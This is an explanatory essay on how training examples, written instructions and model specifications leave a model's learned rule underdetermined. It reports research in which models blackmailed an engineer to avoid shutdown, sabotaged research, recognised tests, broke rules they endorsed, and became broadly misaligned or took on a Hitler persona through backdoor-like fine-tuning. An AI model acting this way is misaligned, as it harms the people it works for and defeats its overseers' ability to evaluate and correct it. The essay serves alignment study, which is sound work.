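Around 1970 Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. After showing an arch made of two upright blocks and one across the top, the teacher might show the same blocks with the uprights touching, marked "not an arch". Winston called this a *near miss*, a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single feature that matters. Because only one thing had changed, the program could identify the gap between the uprights as essential.

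Goldman and Kearns use the same kind of pair in their proof. Their teacher presents a positive example, then repeats it with one relevant feature changed and the label "no". Six examples are enough to teach a rule that accepts peaches within certain limits of weight and width, measured in whole units. Two are at opposite corners of the permitted range, and four are just outside it.

The fruit teacher's kettles are poor negative examples because they differ from her peaches in almost every way. A tennis ball in a peach crate, photographed in the same orchard on the same afternoon, would be much better. It is round like a peach and appears in the same daylight and crate, so a model can no longer rely on any of these features to answer "yes".

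A *contrast set* applies this idea to testing. Someone who knows the task makes small changes to a test example, usually so that the right answer changes. In a test of whether a review is favourable, "the peaches were ripe and sweet" might become "the peaches were hard and sour". A model that has learned to label any mention of peaches as favourable will get the second sentence wrong. Developers can also add edited examples to the training set as *counterfactual examples*. They can change a relevant detail and update the label, or change only something irrelevant and keep the label, such as by pasting the same peach onto a snowy street. RoentMod's edited X-rays are also counterfactual examples, though its developers used them to test models in the experiment described above.

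Another approach is to *balance* the groups. The fruit teacher could divide her pictures into summer fruit, winter fruit, summer objects and winter objects, and give each group equal weight in training. If one photograph in a thousand is a winter orange, with a loss of 5 nats as before, the rule "summer fruit" has an average loss of only 0.005 nats. If winter fruit counts for a quarter of the total, the average loss rises to 5/4 = 1.25 nats, which is 250 times as much, so training pushes the network away from the narrow rule much more strongly.

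The earlier calculation about Spanish code and English prose shows why balance works for a probe. If containing code shifts the average activation by b and being in Spanish shifts it by a, the original training groups had their centres at m + a + b and m − a − b. Now suppose the developer adds English passages with code and Spanish prose in equal numbers:

centre of the code passages = ½[(m + a + b) + (m − a + b)] = m + b

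centre of the prose passages = ½[(m + a − b) + (m − a − b)] = m − b

The language shift a cancels, so the line joining the two centres depends only on the code shift. The probe will then usually sort passages by whether they contain code, even if language is the stronger feature, unless the two shifts point in nearly the same direction.

However, weighting cannot replace missing examples. The teacher can't weight winter oranges she doesn't have, and if she has only one, the network may just memorise it.

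### Training on ties

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. If better answers also tend to be longer, the model may learn to write long answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies a remedy that three of its authors had proposed with Alex Semendinger in an earlier paper. The developer adds *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in something irrelevant, such as length.

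Training on a tie needs no new method. The developer labels the first answer better half the time and the second better the other half. Let m be the margin by which the model scores the first answer above the second. The usual loss for "the first is better" is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so using both labels gives

loss on a tie = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ln(1 + eᵐ)

The loss is smallest, about 1.39, when the model's margin m in favor of the longer answer is 0. If the margin is 2, the loss is about 2.25. Since the answers are equally good, the model can remove the margin only by relying less on length. Once the model has no preference between them, the loss no longer pushes it to change.

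More ordinary pairs would not have the same effect. The researchers proved that a simplified model, whose score is a weighted sum of features, still gives some weight to spurious features after training on unlimited, correctly labelled pairs. Length does help predict the winner in those pairs, so using it lowers the loss. In one experiment with a small neural network, accuracy when the spurious features pointed to the wrong answer stayed at about 25% as the number of pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy rose to around 70% once the set was large enough.

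The earlier paper also tested a language model with about a billion parameters on choosing the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In the training examples, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size also correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training examples | Details still go with quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details favour the worse hotel |
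|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in the details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in the details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties barely reduced performance on pairs like those in training. The runs with ties used more data overall, but that can't explain the difference between the last two rows, since both had the same number of ties.

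The later study tested whether some ties are more useful than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already rates the two answers equally. Moya and colleagues trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured its margin between the two answers in every available tie, and kept the ties with the largest margins. In a version of the hotel task where the irrelevant details favoured the worse hotel, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In another task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

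These gains are large, but the researchers had designed the tasks so that they knew exactly which features were irrelevant. With real answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. A judge who likes flattery may call a flattering answer and a better, plainer one a tie, and training on that pair would teach the model to treat them as equal. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties.

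### Features nobody thought of

Like the tests described earlier, near misses and balanced groups require someone to suspect the right feature first. Training on ties, by contrast, can reduce the model's reliance on a spurious feature that nobody has identified, if the tied answers happen to differ in it.

Varying the examples at random can do something similar for photographs. Suppose there are 1,000 visible features that have nothing to do with being fruit, and the teacher takes 20 pictures in which each feature is present or absent as if by the toss of a coin. A given feature matches the labels perfectly, or reverses them perfectly, with a probability of 2 × (1/2)²⁰. The chance that any of the thousand does is therefore at most

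1,000 × 2 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.2%

Some features would still correlate with the labels by chance, and a network could use them, but these correlations weaken as the collection grows. The correlations in her original collection do not weaken, because they come from where and when she took the pictures.

Madan (2024) argues in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* that the diversity of training data matters, along with its quantity and the network's design. In this account, diverse data leads a network to represent objects the same way when irrelevant conditions change. But random sampling captures only the variation present in the source. If the fruit teacher chose American farms, crates and times of day at random, her examples would still include only American fruit.

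### Combinations that multiply

Varying every feature is much easier than covering every combination. Ten irrelevant yes/no features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each combination could appear with a fruit or with another object, which makes 2,048 cases. With twenty features, there are more than two million.

The teacher needs to show all these combinations only if the learner might treat them as exceptions. A learner limited to conjunctions can't learn "fruit, except on snow at night", so she needn't show it fruit on snow at night. A network could learn such an exception, though its bias may make this unlikely. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, note that the worst-case number of examples needed grows exponentially for many interesting sets of rules. They instead studied the average number for rules made of several conjunctions joined by "or".

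Goldman and Kearns show that a rule of this kind can be taught with a manageable number of examples, at most ℓ + k, if it joins k conjunctions with "or", mentions ℓ features in total and never requires a feature to be absent. A canteen might count an item as a portion of fruit if it is "fruit and fresh, or juice and unsweetened". This rule has two conjunctions and four features, so six examples are enough. But the limit holds only if the learner knows that there are two conjunctions. Otherwise it can always add a third that covers items the teacher hasn't shown, and no small set of examples would rule that out.

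### Features that never come apart

Some features go together outside the training set too. Hospitals often use a portable machine at the bedside to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. A developer who wanted a model to distinguish severe illness from the use of a portable machine would need X-rays of very ill patients taken on the fixed machine, but no doctor would move them just for that. An edited image could supply the missing combination, but only if the person editing it knew exactly how each machine affects an image.

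Developers train language models mainly as chatbots and as assistants with limited powers. In a debate about AI alignment in 2025 and 2026, one participant, who had spent years building neural networks as models of the brain, doubted that good behaviour in these roles would carry over to decisions with far higher stakes. The proposed remedy was to broaden the training set with invented scenarios in which a model might have a chance to evade human control, find itself in a position to run the world, or reason about whether to change its own goals. The scenarios would vary in setting and length, and would make up a small share of training to keep the cost low.

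The proposer compared this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three to five prongs is quite likely to misidentify one with two or six. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, is even further from the training examples. Adding forks like these to the training examples would help, and the proposer hoped that adding unusual decisions would likewise help in teaching good conduct.

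Nobody has a list of the dimensions to broaden. Prongs are easy to count, but one participant had asked researchers for years how to describe which texts lie outside a language model's training distribution, and had found no good way to do it. Another participant observed that intuitions from a flat map are misleading when a model represents text with thousands of numbers. The proposer accepted that a model might represent "honesty" and "honesty when someone can check" separately. As with the fruit teacher, training on examples of honesty could then strengthen mainly the narrower one.

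The proposer also worried about examples that conflict with the rest of training. Developers might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and at the end train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. A system that reasoned well could decide that this conclusion was wrong, and its good answers in training would have given the developers false confidence.

The most concrete objection came from a commenter who thought Anthropic had already tried nearly the same thing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and had made it better at recognising tests. The proposer had assumed this ability was an accident of earlier training, but came to agree with the commenter and called it bad news for alignment. Perhaps the scenarios had been too few and too similar, in which case more varied ones should help, though the proposer couldn't say how much. This was one reading of a company's results in an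 online discussion, not a controlled comparison, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

Every invented scenario is a test, so "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" fit all of them equally. If a teacher's photos of fruit were all taken in daylight, the teacher can add one of a banana in a dim kitchen, but a developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to seize power just to see what it does. Making the scenarios more realistic may only teach the model to notice subtler signs of a test.

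Some models also suspect a test when there isn't one, and Google's Gemini 3 seemed especially prone to this. The proposer thought that a model that mistook every high-stakes decision for a test might behave well when it mattered, but did not want to count on that happening often enough.

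## Can a written instruction settle what the examples leave open?

A teacher can describe cases that she can't show. The fruit teacher may not have a photograph of a winter orange, but if her learner understands English, she can ask "is it a fruit?" Taken literally, that question rules out the narrower interpretation "summer fruit grown in the US."

Even a learner that allows for careless wording should change its mind. In the earlier calculation with 400 kinds of fruit, six American summer fruits left the learner favouring the narrow rule by 64 to 1. Suppose a teacher who meant the narrow rule would forget to mention summer and America only one time in 10,000, while a teacher who meant fruit in general would always ask "is it a fruit?" The odds in favour of "fruit" are then

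10,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 156 to 1

An instruction that says "fruit" helps only if the learner already knows the word. An image classifier that starts from random weights gains nothing from it, whereas a pre-trained language model has read about fruit from many seasons and countries. Wording can also affect fine-tuning. In the feature-strength study, naming the intended feature in the training prompt usually moved the model towards using it.

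### Is a tomato a fruit?

A learner can know a word without knowing exactly what it covers. Botanists define a fruit as the part of a plant that develops from a flower's ovary and holds the seeds, while cooks classify fruit by its taste and when people eat it.

| Item | Fruit to a botanist? | Fruit to a cook? |
|---|---|---|
| Peach | yes | yes |
| Tomato | yes | no |
| Pea pod | yes | no |
| Rhubarb | no | usually |
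| Kettle | no | no |

The teacher's peaches and kettles fit both columns, and so does her question.

In 1883 the US Congress put a 10% duty on imported vegetables and let most fruit in free. John Nix's firm imported tomatoes through New York and sued the customs collector, Edward Hedden, to recover the duty it had paid. Lawyers read dictionary definitions in court. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit but ruled that they were vegetables under the tariff, because people ordinarily call them vegetables and eat them with dinner rather than as dessert. The ruling settled how customs officers should classify tomatoes, but in a biology class the correct answer is still that a tomato is a fruit.

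The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the general problem in 1958, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it's less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases, which somebody has to decide. Lon Fuller replied the same year that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. A working army truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's hard to say whether the rule forbids veterans from putting one on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.

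A longer definition resolves some cases but makes others unclear. If a fruit is defined as "the part of a plant that holds the seeds", a tomato is a fruit, but the learner then has to decide whether a seedless grape is one.

### Two features in every sentence

An instruction can fail by leaving something out as well as by being vague. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a test of how well people and models cope with such omissions. Each item is a short sentence to label X or Y, with two features that could determine the label. The test uses six features, grouped into three pairs. Each feature is the intended one in one task, so there are six tasks.

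| One feature | The other feature | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person or animal | Indoors or outdoors | The researcher is in the museum. |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | He is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| Proper or common noun | Negated or not | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

In the first experiment, the learner saw two labelled sentences in which subject and location went together, such as one about a hawk in a canyon, labelled X, and one about a director in a museum, labelled Y. It then had to label a sentence that separated the two features, such as one about a hiker in a meadow. The answer is X if location matters and Y if subject matters. An *informative* instruction named the feature that mattered. An *uninformative* one replaced the feature's name with the words "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.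 The researchers also recruited 84 people online and gave each person one prompt.

When the instructions didn't name the category, people and many of the models got about half the answers right, as they would by guessing. But people got every negation question right without being told what to look for. They may notice "not" more readily than a proper noun, although only a handful of people saw each task. With informative instructions, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close. The other models, including the original GPT-3, did much worse.

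In the second experiment, the category was always withheld, and the learner saw up to twenty examples, with the correct answer after each one. The features now varied independently. After the first example, each new one has a 1/2 chance of separating the two features, so the chance that both still fit after k examples is

(1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

This is about 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. Tamkin and colleagues compared their results with a *Bayesian oracle*, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples settle the question and then makes no mistakes. Both the models and the human participants fell short of it. The best model did better than the 96 people, though some participants may have got tired or distracted.

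These models date from 2022, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. But the effect of the missing phrase doesn't depend on the model. When two features fit all the instructions and examples a learner has, it can do no better than guess which one is intended, unless it happens to favor the right one.

Models could also learn to handle such tasks better. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it did as well as the model trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement, so the gain came from the ambiguity in the training prompts.

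In a more practical test, a model wrote commands to create cloud storage for named employees. Both examples in the prompt were for employees with Japanese names and put the storage in Japan. The instruction didn't mention location. For employees with other names, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes chose another location. It chose another location much more often for white American names than for Greek or Indian ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the new employee's nearly always settled where the storage went. So would a sentence about location in the instruction, but the user would first have to realise that the examples left the location open.

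One could instead ask the learner to put its rule into words and check the wording. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples of a task and asked for the instruction behind them. They point out that one example may not be enough. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the task could be to list the words containing a T or the words with three letters. People could usually identify the task from five examples. But the best model's instruction for making plurals was to add an "s" to each word, which works for "cat" and fails for "child". For opposites, it wrote "Reverse the input", which could as easily mean spelling the word backwards. So a written rule can be narrower or vaguer than the intended one, even when the examples are good.

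### Instructions to the people who write the examples

Developers often pay people, called *annotators*, to write or label training examples by following written instructions, which normally include some sample answers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 collections of language tasks. They looked for the most common word pattern in each set of samples, then counted how often it appeared in what the annotators wrote.

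On average, 73% of the samples in the instructions for a collection shared one pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the collected examples. One set of instructions asked for questions about how long events last, and all three of its samples used the words "how long". About 88% of the questions that annotators wrote for the test set also used those words, although "what is the duration of" would have worked just as well.

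Perhaps "how long" is simply the normal way to ask. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten people write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the samples.

| Pattern | Share of questions, with samples | Share of questions, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The survey was small, but it suggests that the samples caused much of the pattern and that some of it was ordinary English. Giving annotators more samples didn't reliably help. In five collections, annotators used the pattern more often than it appeared in the samples, and the instructions for those collections contained relatively many samples.

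Models trained only on questions with the common pattern did worse on questions without it. In a numerical reasoning collection, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8 out of 100. After training on the full collection, the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern than on those with it, so including even a minority of them was enough to close the gap in that collection. In most of the other collections, smaller models still did worse on questions without the pattern.

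If the fruit teacher hires photographers and sends them the instruction "photograph some fruit" with a picture of a peach in an orchard, many of their photographs will probably show orchards. The word "fruit" was broad enough, but her sample picture narrowed what the photographers took before the learner saw any of it.

### How a document becomes training

A language model that talks to millions of people needs a much longer instruction than "is it a fruit?" OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written a *Model Spec*, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written a *constitution*. These documents set out principles and rules for a model's behaviour, and developers use them in training. *How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026) compares the aim to describing an ideal colleague.

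Writing a specification doesn't change the model. The essay *Model Specs* gives the reason: "Gradient descent doesn't read English." Developers have to turn a line about persisting with long tasks, for instance, into a set of scenarios, a judge that grades what the model does in them, and a test that tracks whether the model is improving.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic built one set of examples from its constitution:

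1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it.
5. Claude wrote an answer, with extra instructions to follow the constitution. The developers removed these before training.
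6. Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The developers then fine-tuned a model to imitate the final answers. They can also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones with high scores more likely. The scores often come from another model that has a written list of criteria, or *rubric*. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make

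J(θ) = the average of r(x, y)

as large as possible, where x is a request, y is an answer that the model writes, and r is the judge's score.

The document does not appear in this formula. It influences training only through the choice of requests and the scores, so two ways of behaving that get the same scores on every request are equally good under the formula.

Developers can also train a model on text about the document. In *midtraining*, which comes after pre-training and before the model learns to act as an assistant, they train it on many invented articles, stories and reports about how an AI that follows the document behaves. The model is still only learning to predict text, but developers hope these descriptions will influence how it generalizes from later examples.

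### Three judges and one specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how much room a long specification leaves for interpretation. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They then collected answers from twelve models and rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value.

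The researchers kept more than 300,000 varied scenarios, and twelve models from four companies diverged substantially in over 70,000 of them. Those models might well differ because their makers want different things, so the more useful test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three models acting as judges read the full specification and decided whether each answer complied with it. They found that all five answers broke it in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any answer.

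The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, OpenAI's o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Two judges reached the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because judges that flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

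A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission itself as a failure of accuracy. In another, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, citing the specification's principle that a model may push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the specification also lets users transform text that belongs to them.

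Agreement between models doesn't prove that the text is clear, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals conflicted with the Model Spec's principles about presenting any point of view and with its example about helping a tobacco company. But the Model Spec also asks for factual accuracy, so someone could cite it to defend the refusals too.

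Sometimes the specification was not detailed enough to rank answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all of the answers, so training on their verdicts would not favour the more helpful ones.

The researchers designed these requests to cause conflicts, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. The judges were models, and a panel of people might have agreed more. But models like these supply much of the training signal, and if they disagree about what a principle means, choosing a judge is part of specifying the task.

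### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

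The researchers began with about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and didn't take the unethical option. Then they generated examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values in the answer. Finally, they tried examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

| Further training | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
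| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Right actions with reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with 1/28 as much text as in the row above | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they looked least like the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

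Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can work better than showing the action alone, and that doing both works best. Their results fit this, but the better answers came from extra instructions and rewriting, which could have improved them in ways other than adding reasons. Without the final rewriting against the constitution, the advice examples gave a rate of 19% instead of about 1%. A cleaner test would remove only the reasons and keep the quality of the answers the same. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) report in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* that an earlier study by Li and colleagues also found that teaching a model the reasons behind specific behaviours can improve generalisation.

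Anthropic also trained a model on documents about its constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer examples, possibly because they acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

### When the examples contradict the document

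In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how far such documents can make up for incomplete examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow the *Charter*, a list of rules about skill, specialties and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. The Charter never mentions cost, and if any crew qualifies, its rules select exactly one.

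A written description can settle which rule a model learns when the examples fit more than one. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. This repeated the fruit teacher's mistake on purpose, since following the Charter and choosing the cheapest crew both fit every example. When the two rules gave different answers in testing, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. A copy that had read about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

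A few contrary examples weakened the effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the assignments (164 of 8,192) with ones where the clerk broke the Charter to save money, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time. It chose the Charter's crew less often as that crew's price rose. In conversation, however, it still described and endorsed the Charter about as readily as before.

This result is expected from training, because the 164 assignments were the only ones that distinguished the rules, and all of them favoured the cheapest crew. Moving the coin in a few percent of games corrected the video-game program for the same reason. But this also means that a few bad labels can override a long, careful description.

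The documents were also only modestly effective at teaching rules that the examples never showed. In another experiment, all the examples followed the Charter, but they required only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains shrank when the researchers substituted general descriptions for documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models follow the remaining rules less often.

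The documents had little effect on what another model chose when it was trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. When the researchers let it reason before choosing, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

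Anthropic's more encouraging results don't necessarily conflict with these. Its documents, examples and rewards all favoured the same behaviour, whereas Baines and colleagues set them against each other. Baines and colleagues also find that documents help when the later training is complete. They mostly ran each experiment once, in a simple invented setting, and acknowledge that leading companies may have better methods.

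### More precise rules or better judgement?

One response is to write more precise rules. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between judges to find principles that need a clearer definition, more examples or explicit treatment of unusual cases. *Nix v. Hedden* settled one such unclear case by ruling that tomatoes counted as vegetables under tariff law. After a ruling like that, an importer knows what to pay, and anyone can check whether the customs officer charged the right duty. Similarly, if the judges who score a model's answers can apply a rule in the same way, the model's training will be more consistent.

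This work never ends. A list of 3,307 values contains about 5.5 million pairs, any of which could conflict in some situation, and a rule that resolves one conflict may create another. Making a rule more precise can also make it wrong. If the park's rule defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and an engine, the memorial truck would clearly be illegal, whatever the purpose of the ban. Training can also override a precise rule. The Charter was clear, but 164 examples were enough to make a model stop following it.

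The alternative is to teach judgement. Kutasov and colleagues point out that developers can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave, so they would rather teach it why some actions are better than others. A park keeper who knows that the ban exists to keep the park quiet and safe can decide about the truck, roller skates and things invented after the rule was written.

But judgement is hard to check. The three judges of the Model Spec all gave sensible reasons but reached opposite conclusions. A model that gives admirable reasons may have learned only how to give them. Kutasov and colleagues accept that a model could memorise the constitution without adopting it, and the model that endorsed the Charter in conversation but broke it at work shows how this might look from outside. For actions that must never happen, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, a developer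 has good reason to prefer a rule that leaves less to interpretation.

The evidence so far favours giving both reasons and examples that agree with them. The fruit teacher could write "Is it a fruit? This is for a botany lesson", then add a tomato marked "yes" and a stick of rhubarb marked "no". A learner that knows some botany could then work out the pea pod. She would also need to check her assistants' labels, because if they have marked a few cucumbers "no" out of habit, the learner may follow those labels instead of the written instruction.

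## Why can a narrow training set change a language model's behaviour so widely?

The fruit learner rejects bananas because it has picked a rule narrower than the one the teacher meant. A fine-tuned language model can make the opposite mistake and pick a rule that is too broad. Suppose the teacher wants a chatbot to use old names for fruit, so she trains it on a few hundred questions about fruit, each answered with a name from a Victorian seed catalogue. These examples also fit the rule of answering every question as a Victorian would, and the model may learn that rule instead. Researchers have run a very similar experiment with bird names, and in other experiments the unintended rule was much more harmful.

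### Insecure code and the security class

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and didn't mention the flaw. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up paper by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

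The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. In their main test, they asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would ask for if it had one wish. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks.

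They also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code, and the other from the same insecure code, except that the users in its training set had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

The second comparison shows that flawed code alone is not enough to cause the broad change. Only the requests differed, but they changed what the answers implied about the assistant. Someone who puts a security hole in a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious, while someone who writes the same program for a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. The stated context is therefore part of the task specification, and changing it can change which rule a model learns even if every answer stays the same.

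However, the context may not completely remove the broad rule. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the security-class training with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, which gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions in their usual form. But when the prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompt. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned, in part, to behave badly when a conversation resembles the class, a rule that also fits the training examples.

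Other kinds of training data besides insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. For the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle mistakes had a slightly larger effect than cartoonish ones. Data written by people had less effect, making models broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

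### Old bird names

Even harmless examples can change a model's behaviour widely. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards the model answered questions unrelated to birds as though it were still the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

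In a similar experiment, a model learned to use the German names of former German cities now in Poland or Czechia. It then behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model learned to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food, and began giving partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

In one worrying case, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless answers to personal questions, such as who its favourite composer was. Each answer could apply to many people, so a developer checking them one at a time would have found nothing to remove, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans said that the trained model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data.

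Betley and colleagues reproduced some of these results with other companies' models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1. But they chose their cases to demonstrate the effect, and they offer no general way to predict how a given training set will change a model's behaviour.

### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment by comparing three kinds of assistant: a modern one, one that always speaks as if from the nineteenth century, and one that does so only when the subject is birds. A learner that followed Bayes' rule would weigh them like this:

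P(assistant | examples) ∝ P(examples | assistant) × P(assistant)

The first factor on the right is how well the assistant predicts the examples, and the second is how plausible that assistant was before the examples were seen. Suppose a modern assistant would give an old bird name 1% of the time, and each of the other two assistants would give one 50% of the time. Each old name in the examples then multiplies the odds of either one over the modern assistant by 50, so five names multiply them by 50⁵, or about 312 million.

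| Assistant | Weight before training | Weight after five old names |
|---|---|---|
| Modern | 1 | 1 |
| Nineteenth-century on every subject | 1 in a million | 312 |
| Nineteenth-century only on birds | 1 in a billion | 0.3 |

The starting weights are also invented, but their order reflects GPT-4.1's training data. That data includes a great deal of text by or about people in the nineteenth century, but probably none by anyone who writes as if living in the nineteenth century only when discussing birds. Evans gives the same explanation for insecure code. An assistant that sabotages Python programs but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, while fiction and history contain many characters who are bad in general.

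More bird names wouldn't help, just as more peaches didn't help the fruit teacher. The ratio between the two nineteenth-century assistants stays at 1,000 to 1 whether there are five names or 208.

A learner that reasoned by the size principle might conclude from the absence of other questions that the lesson was only about birds. Fine-tuning, like the training of an ordinary classifier, does not use that absence as evidence.

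The fruit classifier and the chatbot therefore make opposite mistakes for similar reasons. Each learns a rule that fits its examples, and its training determines which such rule is easiest to learn. A classifier trained from scratch may rely on something visible in the photographs, such as daylight, while a language model may imitate a whole character or historical period that it already represents.

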